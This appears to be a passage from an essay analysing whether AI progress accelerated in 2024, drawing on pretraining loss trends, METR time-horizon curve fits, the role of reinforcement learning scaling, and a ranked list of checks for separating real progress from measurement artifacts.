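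The fall in loss may also reflect a delay at OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Two years of progress at the old rate would take less than four months at the new rate. But the old rate already includes the stalled years, so normal progress may have been faster and the backlog larger. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling beforehand. This gives gw's explanation some support, although the companies used different texts, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

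Loss can also drift, since newer models might train on more code that resembles OpenAI's, which would make the test text easier to predict. And a sevenfold increase in the rate at which loss falls doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times as fast, because nobody knows how to convert a fall in loss into a gain in capability.

### A faster rate and the future shape of the curve

Evidence that progress sped up in 2024 doesn't show whether it will keep speeding up. Two straight lines that meet at a bend describe a single increase in the rate of progress, while a quadratic describes a rate that keeps increasing. Epoch AI found that several steepening curves predicted later models well, so it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

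*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the revised suite's results and found that they fit about equally well. On average, the straight line reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in September 2028, and the quadratic reaches it in November 2027. A curve that gradually levels off almost never reaches it. The paper also tried a curve that reaches infinity by a finite date, but the data gave no information about when that would be. Adding the older models produced a visible bend that no single smooth curve fit well. The results can therefore be good evidence that progress sped up in the past, even though they provide almost no evidence about the next few years.

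Forecasters have to base their predictions partly on what caused the speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* attributed it to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of their computing. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months gives no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, although the comparison is imperfect because the tasks changed.

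Commenters on that post pointed out that horizons at 80% success seemed to return to a slower trend after o3. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because under METR's formula the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates only if the slope of the success curve changes between models. Differences in the fitted slopes seem to be mostly noise.

Progress could keep accelerating if AI increasingly speeds up AI research. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported a METR finding that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may instead be the same one OpenAI had in 2024, delayed because Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning later. In that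 case, each company sped up once, and their combined record gives little reason to expect another increase.

### Checks that could separate progress from artifact

Several checks could help settle whether the 2024 acceleration was real. They are ranked here from strongest to weakest.

1. **Test old and new models on fresh private tasks.** The tasks should range from minutes to days, have measured human times, and be chosen without looking at any model's results. Evaluators would try the same few scaffolds on every model. If the bend in 2024 remained, most of the measurement explanations would fail together. The main obstacles are the cost of timing people on long tasks and the loss of access to many older models.
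2. **Refit the existing data without the suspected joins.** METR could fit its trend to HCAST tasks alone, using models released since 2023. If the bend survived, the boundary with the SWAA tasks couldn't have caused it. Epoch AI could likewise recalculate its index from only the benchmarks released before 2024. Lewis didn't try this because so little data might hide a real bend, so finding the bend would be much more informative than failing to find it.
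3. **Compare the dates at which different developers sped up.** A fault in a shared scale should affect every developer's models at about the same capability level. A new training method should affect each developer when it adopts the method. Doing this properly would take more results for each company than the public data contain.
4. **Measure several companies' losses on the same text.** This would show whether pretraining sped up across the industry in 2026 or mainly at OpenAI. It can't test the 2024 acceleration well, because loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.
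5. **Fit more curves to the existing scores.** This can show whether a bend is larger than the noise, but any bias in the scores affects every curve.
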